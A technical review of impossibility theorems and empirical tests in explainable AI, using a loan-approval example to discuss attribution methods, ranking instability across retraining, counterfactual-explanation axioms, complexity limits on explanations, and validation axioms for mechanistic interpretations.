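That failure affects a single point, but Integrated Gradients fails over a much wider range. Suppose f(x) = e^(−x²), which peaks at 0, the baseline is 0, and a user who can move at most δ wants to lower the output by some factor. The score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Any user to the right of δ who reads the negative score as a direction will move left, which raises the output. They would have to move more than 2δ to reach a lower output on the other side of the peak.

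Fokkema and colleagues also tried SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs near the input. They drew 53 grey pictures of a user icon with varying contrast and built a classifier like the website's. For one rejected picture, each method scored all pixels equally. The score was zero for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME with its default settings, a tiny negative number for SHAP, and a large positive number for LIME with hand-drawn regions. Changing every pixel by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these scores would help the user, who only needed to darken the background. This toy experiment shows that the failure happens in standard software, but it doesn't measure how often.

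Counterfactual explanations lack robustness instead. If a lender refuses every applicant whose file falls inside a circle, the nearest approved file is directly outwards from the centre, so two similar applicants on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice.

### Lists of options and simpler models

Fokkema and colleagues would give recourse priority over robustness when the two conflict, which seems right for an applicant. Someone who moves towards the nearest approved file also moves away from the jump, because that file remains the nearest all the way there. The jump matters more to people whose data contain small errors, or who compare their letter with a neighbour's. The files whose two nearest approved files are at exactly the same distance form a set of zero volume, but they still matter to the lender because everyone close to such a file has near neighbours with very different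 advice. In extreme cases, everyone is close to one.

A lender could avoid the conflict by using a simpler model. If the set of approved files is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its members, each applicant has a single nearest approved file, which changes continuously as the applicant's file changes. Linear models with an approval threshold meet this condition. The picture check does not, because the picture halfway between acceptable ones at −1 and +1 has no contrast. Fokkema and colleagues consider the condition very restrictive.

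Describing the input differently can also help. The website's rule is a simple threshold on contrast, |x|, so "increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected user, although the user still has to work out how to do it. This only helps when somebody can find a description in which the model is simple.

The remaining suggestion, a preliminary idea from Fokkema and colleagues, is to report a set of attributions rather than one. If the website lists only the changes within the user's reach, the list still changes abruptly when an option comes into reach. With a reach of 1.2, though, any two users whose pictures differ by less than 0.4 share at least one option. If the website lists both directions with their distances, regardless of the user's reach, the conflict goes away. A user at −0.3 reads "0.7 darker or 1.3 lighter", a user at −0.29 reads "0.71 darker or 1.29 lighter", and each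 can decide what is feasible. With many features, the number of options can become unmanageable, so somebody has to choose which to show, and that choice can also change abruptly.

### Rankings that do not survive retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, is about rankings of features by overall importance, usually the average size of a feature's SHAP score over many inputs. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it ranks one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. The proof of their theorem needs only the two equally good models that the Rashomon property provides, one relying more on income and the other on savings. A stable, full ranking ranks the same one of these two features higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

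Taken literally, this definition of "faithful" makes the demand for a full ranking redundant, because no single ranking can be faithful to both models, and a tie is faithful to neither. Allowing ties avoids the conflict only under a weaker definition, in which a ranking is faithful if it never puts a feature above one that matters more to the model. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker definition later in the paper, when they treat a tie as involving no unfaithfulness. The theorem is true under both definitions, but their summary of it as "pick two" is correct only under the weaker one.

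They also wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but the theorem is about methods that have both.

The ranking theorem follows almost directly from the Rashomon property, so its scope depends on when that property holds. Caraker and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. Suppose income and savings are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping the two columns leaves their relation to repayment unchanged. If a model relies more on income, swapping its two inputs produces a model that relies more on savings and predicts equally well on average. A training procedure with no built-in preference between the features is equally likely to produce either model, so chance determines which feature ranks higher.

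Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make them so. Caraker and colleagues conclude from their experiments that instability requires both correlation and similar importance. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which presents the coin flip as a fact about correlated pairs in general. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important in the models and always ranks higher. Two measures of tumour cell size in a well-known breast cancer dataset have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flips 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%.

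It is less clear how similar the features must be. In one of their simulations with a correlation of 0.9, flips continued until the two features' effects differed by 1.0, for instance 1.5 against 0.5. In another with the same correlation, they stopped at a difference of 0.2.

### What the Lean proofs cover

The proof-checking program Lean has verified 305 theorems and lemmas that accompany the paper. They rest on 16 axioms, but the main theorem uses none of these. It takes the Rashomon property as a hypothesis, so Lean has confirmed that the conclusion follows wherever the property holds, but not whether a particular lender's training procedure has it. A proof checker also accepts theorems with unnecessary hypotheses, like the one above.

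The numerical results are more open to error because they depend on axioms about how boosted trees behave. Lean can detect contradictions among axioms, and it detected two in an early version. One axiom had implied that features dominate equally often in any collection of models, even copies of the same model. However, Lean cannot check whether an axiom matches the behavior of real software.

### Lopsided credit in boosted trees

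Gradient boosting, a popular method for tables of data such as loan files, builds decision trees one after another, and each tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left. If income and savings carry much the same information, whichever the first tree happens to use takes most of the credit. Let ρ be their correlation and give each feature a variance of 1. Once the trees have used income, the part of savings that income does not predict has a variance of only 1 − ρ². Caraker and colleagues therefore assume that, of T splits in total, the feature that came first gets T/(2 − ρ²) and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between the two is

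1/(1 − ρ²)

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. They compared this with the ratio of split counts in models they trained on artificial data:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One split per tree | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
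| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The imbalance tends to grow with correlation, but far more slowly than the formula predicts, partly because a single split captures only 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Caraker and colleagues correct for this by replacing ρ² with αρ², and α = 0.60 fits trees with one split quite well. With this correction, the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.60) = 2.5, so the unlimited growth claimed in the abstract occurs only in the idealised model.

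The mechanism itself has better support. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), compares many independent models with one very large boosted model with the same total number of trees. The large model, in which every tree depends on the ones before it, had the least reproducible attributions of any method tested. In a random forest, each tree learns independently, and Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows.

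### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets, then looked for pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 whose order differed in more than 10% of the models. They found at least one such pair in 52 datasets, or 68%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

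The paper's introduction describes this as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey counted a flip anywhere in the ranking, including between two features that hardly matter. Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is near 10%. They overlook errors in the other direction, although by their own calculation a pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 30 such independent pairs, the survey would label it unstable about 90% of the time. This probably explains some of the difference between small and large datasets.

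Other experiments show more directly that retraining can change explanations that matter. Caraker and colleagues explained a single neural network 20 times with a version of SHAP that relies on random sampling, and 11% of feature pairs were unstable. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, 87% of pairs were unstable. They also trained 25 models in a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model.

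Nothing changes if the lender keeps its model. Boosting software that uses all the data for every tree gives the same model for every seed, so rankings change only when the data or settings do.

### Averaging and the price of ties

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, trains M models independently and averages each feature's importance across them. As M grows, the averages for interchangeable features converge, and DASH reports a tie. In simulations, using 25 models reduced the flip rate between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the explanation of a single model had no effect, because the variation comes from training. On real data, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that DASH raised stability from 0.339 to 0.925 for the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 for California house prices, where it was already high.

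The number of models needed for a flip rate of 5% is about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is how much that difference varies between models. For the two measures of cell size, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. The paper's summary promises flip rates below 1% with 25 models, but this pair still flipped about 30% of the time with that many. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models. However, they had trained only 50, so every average of that size was presumably the same average.

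Averages over real models are almost never exactly equal, so a rule is needed to decide when two features tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend a significance test, which declares a tie when the difference could easily be noise. Which features tie then depends partly on the number of models, so two auditors with different computing budgets could report different rankings. These ties also need not be transitive. Income may tie with savings, and savings with collateral, while income ranks clearly above collateral. The natural result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) had already derived partial orders from consensus among equally good models.

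The larger problem is that an average over models may not describe any of them. Suppose half of the retrained models give income an importance of 10 and savings 2, and the other half do the reverse. DASH reports 6 for each, which is wrong for every model, including the one used to refuse the applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns. They aim DASH at the latter and suggest, with a warning, that people debugging a deployed model also look at its own SHAP scores.

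A lender could avoid the mismatch by setting loan limits with the average output of its 25 models. The Shapley values of an average of several models are the average of their Shapley values, so the averaged scores would explain those limits exactly. This works only if the lender averages the signed scores for each applicant, whereas DASH averages their absolute values. The lender would also have to run all 25 models for every application, and a retrained set of 25 would still differ slightly from the previous one.

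### Checks for proxy discrimination

A lender barred from using race can still discriminate through a proxy, a feature such as postcode that carries information about race. Caraker and colleagues consider an auditor who computes SHAP scores for one trained model and flags the proxy if it ranks above a legitimate feature such as income. They argue that if the two features are correlated and similarly important, the auditor has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy, and audits of two separately trained models will disagree half the time.

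This is right for features of equal average importance. But the theorem's condition for "similar" is too loose, since it allows the average difference in importance to be as large as one standard deviation of the variation between models. At that limit, by the paper's formula for flip rates, the auditor would flag the proxy either 84% or 16% of the time, depending on which feature matters more.

The result also concerns different models from the same training procedure. Two auditors who examine the lender's deployed model with the same method and data will get the same ranking, apart from sampling noise, and that ranking will correctly reflect the model's SHAP scores. So an applicant who complains about a past refusal has little reason to care how a retrained model would have ranked the features. Stability across retraining matters when the auditor is judging the training procedure, or when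 a certificate is supposed to stay valid after the lender's next update. It also matters if the lender can choose which model to show, because the lender could retrain until income ranks above postcode, pass the audit, and go on refusing much the same people.

Averaging over 25 models would expose that trick, but a ranking would still not be a good test for discrimination. A model can rely heavily on postcode even if it relies on income a little more, and a tie between the two doesn't show whether both matter a lot or neither does. To check whether the deployed model uses postcode, the auditor can change the postcode in a sample of files and see which decisions change. A model that passes this test may still make the same refusals based on income, which carries some of the same information about race.

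## Why an explanation cannot always exist, be short and be exact

An auditor who changes a feature to see whether the decision changes is looking for a counterfactual explanation. Such explanations need no scores or rankings, but they have their own impossibility theorems. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* states nine axioms for them, and an example with a very small lender shows how the axioms conflict.

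### Nine axioms and one small lender

Suppose a lender asks whether an applicant has a steady income and whether they have collateral, and approves only people with both. Ana has an income but no collateral. Ben has collateral but no income. The lender refuses both. An explainer returns a set of explanations for each applicant, and each explanation is a list of feature values, such as "no collateral". The axioms are:

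- Success: every applicant gets at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: no explanation is an empty list.
- Equivalence: applicants with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation lists only values that the applicant has.
- Coreness: an explanation lists only values that everyone with the same decision has.
- Sceptical Validity: changing all the listed values and nothing else changes the decision, whatever the new values are.
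- Novelty: an explanation lists only values that the applicant does not have.
- Strong Validity: nobody who has all the listed values gets the applicant's decision.
- Weak Validity: giving the applicant the listed values changes their decision.

Ana and Ben have no values in common, so Coreness allows them only an empty list. Non-Triviality forbids empty lists and Success requires an explanation, so no explainer can satisfy all three axioms.

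Equivalence also leads to conflicts, because it requires Ana and Ben to get the same explanation. Feasibility would let that explanation list only values they both have, and Novelty only values neither has, but there are no values of either kind. Success, Non-Triviality and Equivalence together therefore conflict with Feasibility and, separately, with Novelty. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity also conflict, because the only list that guarantees approval for anyone is "income and collateral", which Novelty rules out for Ana since she already has an income.

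The conflict between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity arises only when a feature has more than two values. Suppose collateral can be a house, a car or nothing, and the lender accepts only houses. Cleo has neither income nor collateral. Whichever of her values she changes, the lender may still refuse her, since she could end up with an income and a car. The remaining two conflicts follow from the definitions. If an explanation lists only values that Cleo already has, it cannot also consist of new ones, and giving her those values changes nothing. Success and Feasibility therefore conflict with the combination of Non-Triviality and Novelty, and also with Weak Validity.

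Five explainers are enough to prove that the only obstacles are these seven sets and some simple implications between the axioms. Every possible combination of axioms is part of one row below.

| What the explainer returns | Ana's explanation | Axioms it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | All except Success |
| An empty list | Empty | Success, Equivalence, Feasibility, Coreness, Novelty |
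| Values that rule out the decision for anyone | "Income and collateral" | Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Sceptical, Strong and Weak Validity |
| Values the applicant lacks and someone with another decision has | "Collateral" | Success, Non-Triviality, Novelty, Sceptical and Weak Validity |
| Values the applicant has and someone with another decision lacks | "No collateral" | Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility |

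Sceptical Validity holds in two of these rows only because it places no condition on lists that include values the applicant does not have.

The lender can tell Ana "income and collateral", a rule that holds for everyone, or "collateral", advice for her that works only if the rest of her file stays the same. If she inherited a house and gave up her job to renovate it, the lender would refuse her again. No single list can have the advantages of both, but the lender could send her both and say what each guarantees. According to the paper, nearly all existing explainers give only the individual kind of advice.

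Even that advice may not exist if the list can include only things a person can change, which excludes age, for example. Finding even one such list is also NP-hard if the classifier is an arbitrary Boolean formula, so no known method is fast in every case. The nine axioms do not include robustness, which Fokkema and colleagues showed can conflict with recourse. Requiring it would restrict the choice further.

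### Short descriptions run out

The nine axioms set no limit on an explanation's length. The standard measure of how far a string of data can be shortened is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to another programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the string.

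The following illustration is original to this report. Suppose a lender asks ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible files, and the lender can approve or refuse each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies. But there are fewer than 2²⁰¹ descriptions of up to 200 bits, which is about 28 characters of plain text, so at most one policy in 2⁸²³ has an exact description that short. Even with up to 1,000 bits, fewer than one policy in eight million has an exact description. If a description may be wrong about up to a fifth of the files, 200 bits are still enough for fewer than one policy in 2⁸⁰.

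*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) develops a theory from this kind of argument. Its central theorem is that an explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also be a program for the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation. The theorem doesn't limit how small the difference can be, so an explanation that differed from the model on only one applicant in a million would satisfy it.

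One of Rao's stronger claims is false for large n. It concerns a random yes-or-no function of n binary inputs, whose full table of outputs has 2ⁿ entries. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than this table is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the entries. But an explanation could record 60% of the table exactly and give whichever answer is more common among the rest, so it would be wrong on at most 20% of the entries. Rao's proof does work for explanations of up to about 18% of the table's length.

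Rao also argues that local explanations can be much shorter than global ones, which is clearly right for a small enough neighbourhood. Suppose an applicant's loan limit is 3,000 euros, and the limit changes by at most 500 euros for every 1,000 euros of income. Then "about 3,000 euros" is accurate to within 500 euros for everyone who earns within 1,000 euros of the applicant and otherwise has the same file. That explanation is short and nearly exact, but the applicant can't learn from it what to change. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof divides the space into cells and looks up a value for each, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

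Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error, and suggests that some current proposals implicitly require all three. The count above supports a weaker claim, that if firms may deploy any model, some models will have no exact explanation within the regulator's length limit. A particular lender may still be able to meet the requirements, and a regulator could also restrict which models lenders use.

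### Performance as a fourth condition

Rao's central theorem takes the model as given, so one could avoid it by choosing a simpler model, though that model may perform worse in a complex environment. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI operates in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

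Interpretability is hard to define, so shortness, which it requires, is used in its place. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision. A model's weights meet this condition but are not short. A small language model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each has 56 billion bits of weights. Someone reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading them all would take about 14 years.

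Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives to the correct output y for input x, ℓ the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on x, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Then

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. The proof turns the explanation into a program for y:

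1. The program contains the explanation, which takes ℓ bits, and a marker for where it ends, which takes about 2 log(ℓ + 1).
2. It computes the probability of each possible output from the explanation, and places the outputs side by side on the line from 0 to 1, each on a segment as long as its probability.
3. It also contains a binary fraction that picks out the segment belonging to y. This takes about −log Q(y|x) bits, because longer segments need fewer digits.
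4. It finds the segment and prints y.

No program for y can be shorter than C(y|x), which gives the inequality. Averaging over inputs and outputs extends it to the whole environment.

Suppose the shortest program for the correct answer has 10,000 bits and the AI gives that answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must be about 9,000 bits long, or 1,300 characters, which a person could read in little more than a minute.

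The theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the output, because a program for y can contain y. For a detailed image, that may still be millions of bits, far more than anyone could take in. A loan decision is only one bit, so the theorem places no real constraint on its explanation. The theorem matters for lending only if the output is a whole table of decisions, and then it amounts to much the same thing as counting policies.

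Complexity that comes from chance doesn't lengthen the explanation either. A thousand fair coin tosses have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best predictor gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The term −log Q(y|x) then accounts for all the complexity, and "the coin is fair" is a complete explanation. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the right outputs are predictable but hard to describe. In an extreme example from the paper, the correct answer is always the same long, patternless string.

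Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incompletely faithful. This is plausible for systems that generate long texts or images, but it depends on the hypothesis that good outputs in these settings are complex, and they accept that no calculation can confirm it. "Always" is too strong for simpler systems, because a lender that adds up points from a table can publish the table as an exact explanation. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

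### Approximations that fit in one place

The usual substitute for an exact explanation is a simple model that is accurate near the case in question. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight attribution methods all work this way. Each fits a weighted sum of the features to the model, but the methods use different neighbourhoods of the input and different measures of error. Plain gradients use tiny random changes to the input, and SmoothGrad uses larger ones. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, shrinks the whole input by a random factor. LIME and a common version of SHAP switch features on and off.

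The gradient and Integrated Gradients give different explanations of f(x) = x² at x = 1. The gradient is 2, which corresponds to the line 2x − 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 1, which gives the line x. At x = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21, the gradient's line is closer, giving 1.2 compared with 1.1 for the line x. But the line x is exact at x = 0, where the gradient's line gives −1 instead of 0.

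Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least d. This is because every simple model has an error of at least d at some point, and a neighbourhood can be chosen to include it. That point may be far from the applicant, so the theorem alone is no reason to distrust a local explanation. If the model being explained is itself simple, d is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere.

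Their experiments show that the choice of neighbourhood matters in practice. They trained models on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization and on 9,871 applications for home equity credit, then explained 100 random test cases. They tested each method in the usual way, by altering the features it ranked highest or lowest. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. An auditor could therefore determine which method scores best by choosing how to alter the features.

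For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return a linear model's weights, as plain gradients do. Integrated Gradients instead returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The recommended methods suit questions about the effect of changing a feature, but not questions about how much a feature contributed.

### Models that people deploy

One objection to the counting arguments is that nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies are noise that no lender would use. In a typical policy, the decision on one file is unrelated to the decision on a file that differs in a single answer. A policy that assigns 0 to 255 points to each of ten answers and approves applicants whose total is above a cut-off fits in 92 bits, plus a fixed rule for reading the table of points.

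This objection holds for points tables and small decision trees, but it is less clear whether it holds for large networks. They are not typical functions, but nobody knows the length of their shortest descriptions (their Kolmogorov complexity), and no general procedure can compute it. An auditor's failure to find a short, exact explanation is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and a lender cannot cite these theorems as proof that its own model is too complex to explain. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. If they are right, the objection helps only lenders whose models are simple.

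An approximate explanation with a stated error may be enough for many purposes, but the kind of error matters. Rao distinguishes the average error over a population from the largest error on any single input. A rule that agrees with the model for 98% of applicants has a low average error, but the 2% for whom it disagrees might all live in the same neighbourhood.

The average error is fairly easy to measure. If a rule and the model agree on 300 randomly chosen files, an auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of the population. This test requires no assumption about the model's complexity, and it works for any explanation that predicts outputs, including a mechanistic interpretation. Limiting the worst error would require checking every file or knowing something about the model's structure. But before sending a refusal letter, the lender can at least check that the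 rule matches the model's decision for that applicant.

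## A set of axioms for valid mechanistic interpretation and how it fares in tests

A rule that agrees with a lender's model on 300 files may still describe the wrong computation. The network might compare debts with collateral while the rule compares debts with income, and the two comparisons might rarely lead to different outputs. Matching outputs are not enough to support a mechanistic interpretation, because it also describes the steps between input and output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) state four axioms that such an interpretation should satisfy, and measure how well interpretations of two small networks satisfy them.

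### Two programs cut into matching parts

Palumbo and colleagues borrow from abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for analysing a program through a simplified version of it, such as one that tracks only whether each number is positive or negative. They treat the network as a program that works on lists of numbers, and the interpretation as a program that works on things people can name. The analyst divides both into the same number of parts.

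The proposed interpretation of the lender's network has two steps. The first calculates an applicant's ratio of debts to income, and the second compares that ratio with a threshold and refuses anyone above it. At each cut, the analyst also supplies two translation functions. The abstraction function α reads the ratio from the network's activations. The concretization function γ produces activations for a given ratio, for instance the average activations of applicants who have it.

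The axioms compare values for exact equality, and two long decimals are almost never exactly equal. The interpretation must therefore use discrete values, such as a ratio rounded to a whole percentage.

### The four axioms

Write t(x) for the network's output on input x, Tᵢ(x) for its activations after part i, and Rᵢ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into an output. Write hᵢ for step i of the interpretation and Hᵢ for its first i steps run in sequence. P is the probability over inputs from a distribution that the analyst chooses, and ε is the error allowed. For every part i:

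- **Prefix equivalence:** P[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε. The network and the interpretation start from the same file and reach the same ratio, and then the same decision.
- **Component equivalence:** P[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε. Each step gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous value. For example, the threshold step must reach the network's decision from the ratio found in the network's activations.
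- **Prefix replaceability:** P[t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x))))] ≥ 1 − ε. The interpretation calculates the ratio, γ turns it into activations, and the rest of the network still reaches its usual decision.
- **Component replaceability:** P[t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε. The output survives when the interpretation takes over step i alone.

Equivalence is easy to satisfy trivially at an intermediate cut. If α gives every set of activations the same label and the interpretation always predicts that label, they match perfectly. Replaceability then fails, because γ can only produce one set of activations for all applicants. Requiring both axioms also helps in less artificial cases. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that a network can represent information without using it, and cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties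 that their task did not require. Reading a ratio from the activations is therefore weak evidence about how the network decides. The evidence is stronger if the network makes the same decisions from activations that γ has rebuilt from the ratio alone.

To check an axiom, the analyst runs the comparison on a sample of inputs and counts the failures. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, which is about 3/n if there are no failures in n tests. Their lowest error, 0.0000374, therefore means all of the roughly 80,000 test inputs passed. The check takes little compute, but it measures only the average failure rate over the chosen distribution.

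They also propose, but do not test, two informal axioms. Both involve a compiler that turns the interpretation back into a network. Under the strong one, at least one compiled network must match the original exactly, including its weights. The weak one requires only the same architecture and number of parameters, so meeting it would show that a network of this kind could carry out the interpretation, but not that this one does. Researchers have built compilers from a small programming language called RASP to transformers, the type of network behind language models, but Palumbo and colleagues consider both axioms hard to establish in practice.

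### Why checking each part is not enough

Suppose a network has 20 parts, and each step of its interpretation is wrong for 5% of applicants. If each step is wrong for different applicants, the errors cover every applicant, and the interpretation's final output could be wrong for all of them. Component equivalence would still hold for every part with ε = 0.05.

Palumbo and colleagues prove that the prefix error after i parts is at most i × ε. The interpretation's value after part i is right if its value after part i − 1 was right and step i makes no mistake, so each part adds at most ε to the error. With ε at 5%, as in this example, the bound reaches 100% at 20 parts. If the mistakes were independent, the bound would fall to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which is still far too high to be useful.

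Component replaceability gives no such bound unless γ exactly reverses α at every cut and every part of the network is invertible. Ordinary networks generally aren't invertible. ReLU units, for example, turn every negative input into zero.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

The main test case is a network for 2-SAT, a standard logic problem. The network must decide whether a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", made of clauses with two conditions each, has an assignment of true and false to its variables that satisfies every clause. In this example, setting A to true and B and C to false works. Palumbo and colleagues used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are 32 possible assignments. Their two-layer transformer classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

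They first looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. In the first block, the second condition of each clause mainly attends to itself and to the condition before it, which suggests this block collects the conditions into clauses. In the second block, only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons have a real effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each tends to activate when particular assignments satisfy the formula. They therefore interpreted the network as collecting the clauses, trying out assignments, and answering "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active.

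The clauses that α extracted from the first block matched the interpretation's clauses for every test formula, which gives the error of 0.0000374. The activations that γ produces contain only a standard version of each clause and none of the other information the block had stored. This changes the final answer for about 4% of formulas, giving a replaceability error of 0.0418.

### Two readings that swap places

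Palumbo and colleagues compared two kinds of rules for when each hidden neuron is active. The simpler kind is a list of assignments, and the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other kind is a small decision tree, which can also include assignments that keep the neuron inactive. For one neuron, the simple rule is "active if assignment FTTFF satisfies the formula", where the letters give the truth values of the five variables. Its decision tree adds "unless FFFFT or TTTTT also satisfies it".

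| Hidden layer | Decision trees | Simpler readings |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence error | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Replaceability error | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

The prefix and component versions of each axiom give the same figures here because the interpretation of the first block is almost perfect. The decision trees predict which neurons are active more accurately than the simpler interpretations do, but substituting the simpler interpretations into the network changes its final answers less often.

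The equivalence errors are less bad than they look, because a formula passes only if the reading is right for all 34 neurons. If the mistakes were independent, an equivalence error of 0.182 would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron, and 0.309 to about 1.1%.

The low replaceability errors are weaker evidence for the interpretations than they seem, because an interpretation can match the network's outputs by describing the task correctly, whether or not it describes the network. The network gives the wrong answer to about 0.24% of formulas, so a perfect 2-SAT solver would disagree with it that often, even if the solver worked in a different way. The simpler readings have an error of 0.29%, which is close to that. They never classify an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable, because every rule requires some assignment to satisfy the formula. This is also true of the decision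 trees, but their exceptions can switch off neurons for satisfiable formulas, which probably explains most of their extra disagreements with the network.

The axioms are consistent, since an interpretation could satisfy all four perfectly, and these two satisfy them to some degree. But different axioms can rank two interpretations in opposite orders, and then the tolerances determine which one passes. Palumbo and colleagues' definition uses a single ε for all four axioms. With ε = 0.2, only the decision trees pass. If an auditor instead allowed an equivalence error of 0.35 and a replaceability error of 0.01 for this layer, only the simpler readings would pass.

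Palumbo and colleagues also used this network to show why the prefix axioms are needed. They replaced 1% of the clauses in the interpretation's first step with random ones, most of which made no difference to the final answer. Under component equivalence, the error for that step rose from almost zero to 0.094, but the errors for the later steps stayed the same. Prefix equivalence also showed the effect on the final answer, where the error rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

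Component checks can also greatly overstate an interpretation's overall error. For the undamaged decision-tree version, the component equivalence errors add up to about 0.186, but the interpretation as a whole disagrees with the network on only 1.3% of formulas. The answer depends on whether any neuron is active, so a mistake about one neuron often doesn't change it.

### Modular addition and what counts as equal

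The other test case is a well-known network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. According to their interpretation, the network works in three steps:

1. It represents each number by the sines and cosines of angles at five frequencies.
2. It combines these, using trigonometric identities, into the sines and cosines for the sum a + b.
3. It picks the number c that makes the sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies wₖ as large as possible. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

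The first two steps produce continuous values, so the analyst must decide when two values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues rounded the angles to three decimal places. For the second step, they counted two states as equal if both led to the same results in the rest of the network and the rest of the interpretation. With these definitions, the error was 0.000335, which means no failures in about 8,900 test cases. But when they rounded the second step's values to one decimal place instead, the equivalence error was 1.

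Neither figure measures how close the interpretation's values are to the network's. The second step produces ten numbers, and under the rounding definition all ten must match after rounding. If each were off by 0.05, it would round differently about half the time, so all ten would match in only about one case in a thousand. The other definition doesn't count differences that leave the results unchanged, so it adds little to what replaceability already tests. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this definition limits how well the equivalence axioms can validate the network's internal behaviour. The typical distance between the two sets of values would be more informative than either figure.

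### What the analyst is free to choose

Several choices, including how equality is defined, can decide whether an interpretation passes. In each row below, the network and the general idea of the interpretation stay the same.

| Choice | Error with one option | Error with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the order of the two conditions in a clause matters (2-SAT, equivalence) | 0.0000374 if it doesn't | 0.849 if it does |
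| How strongly γ activates a neuron (2-SAT with decision trees, replaceability) | 0.0128 at a strength of 2 | 0.249 at a strength of 0.5 |
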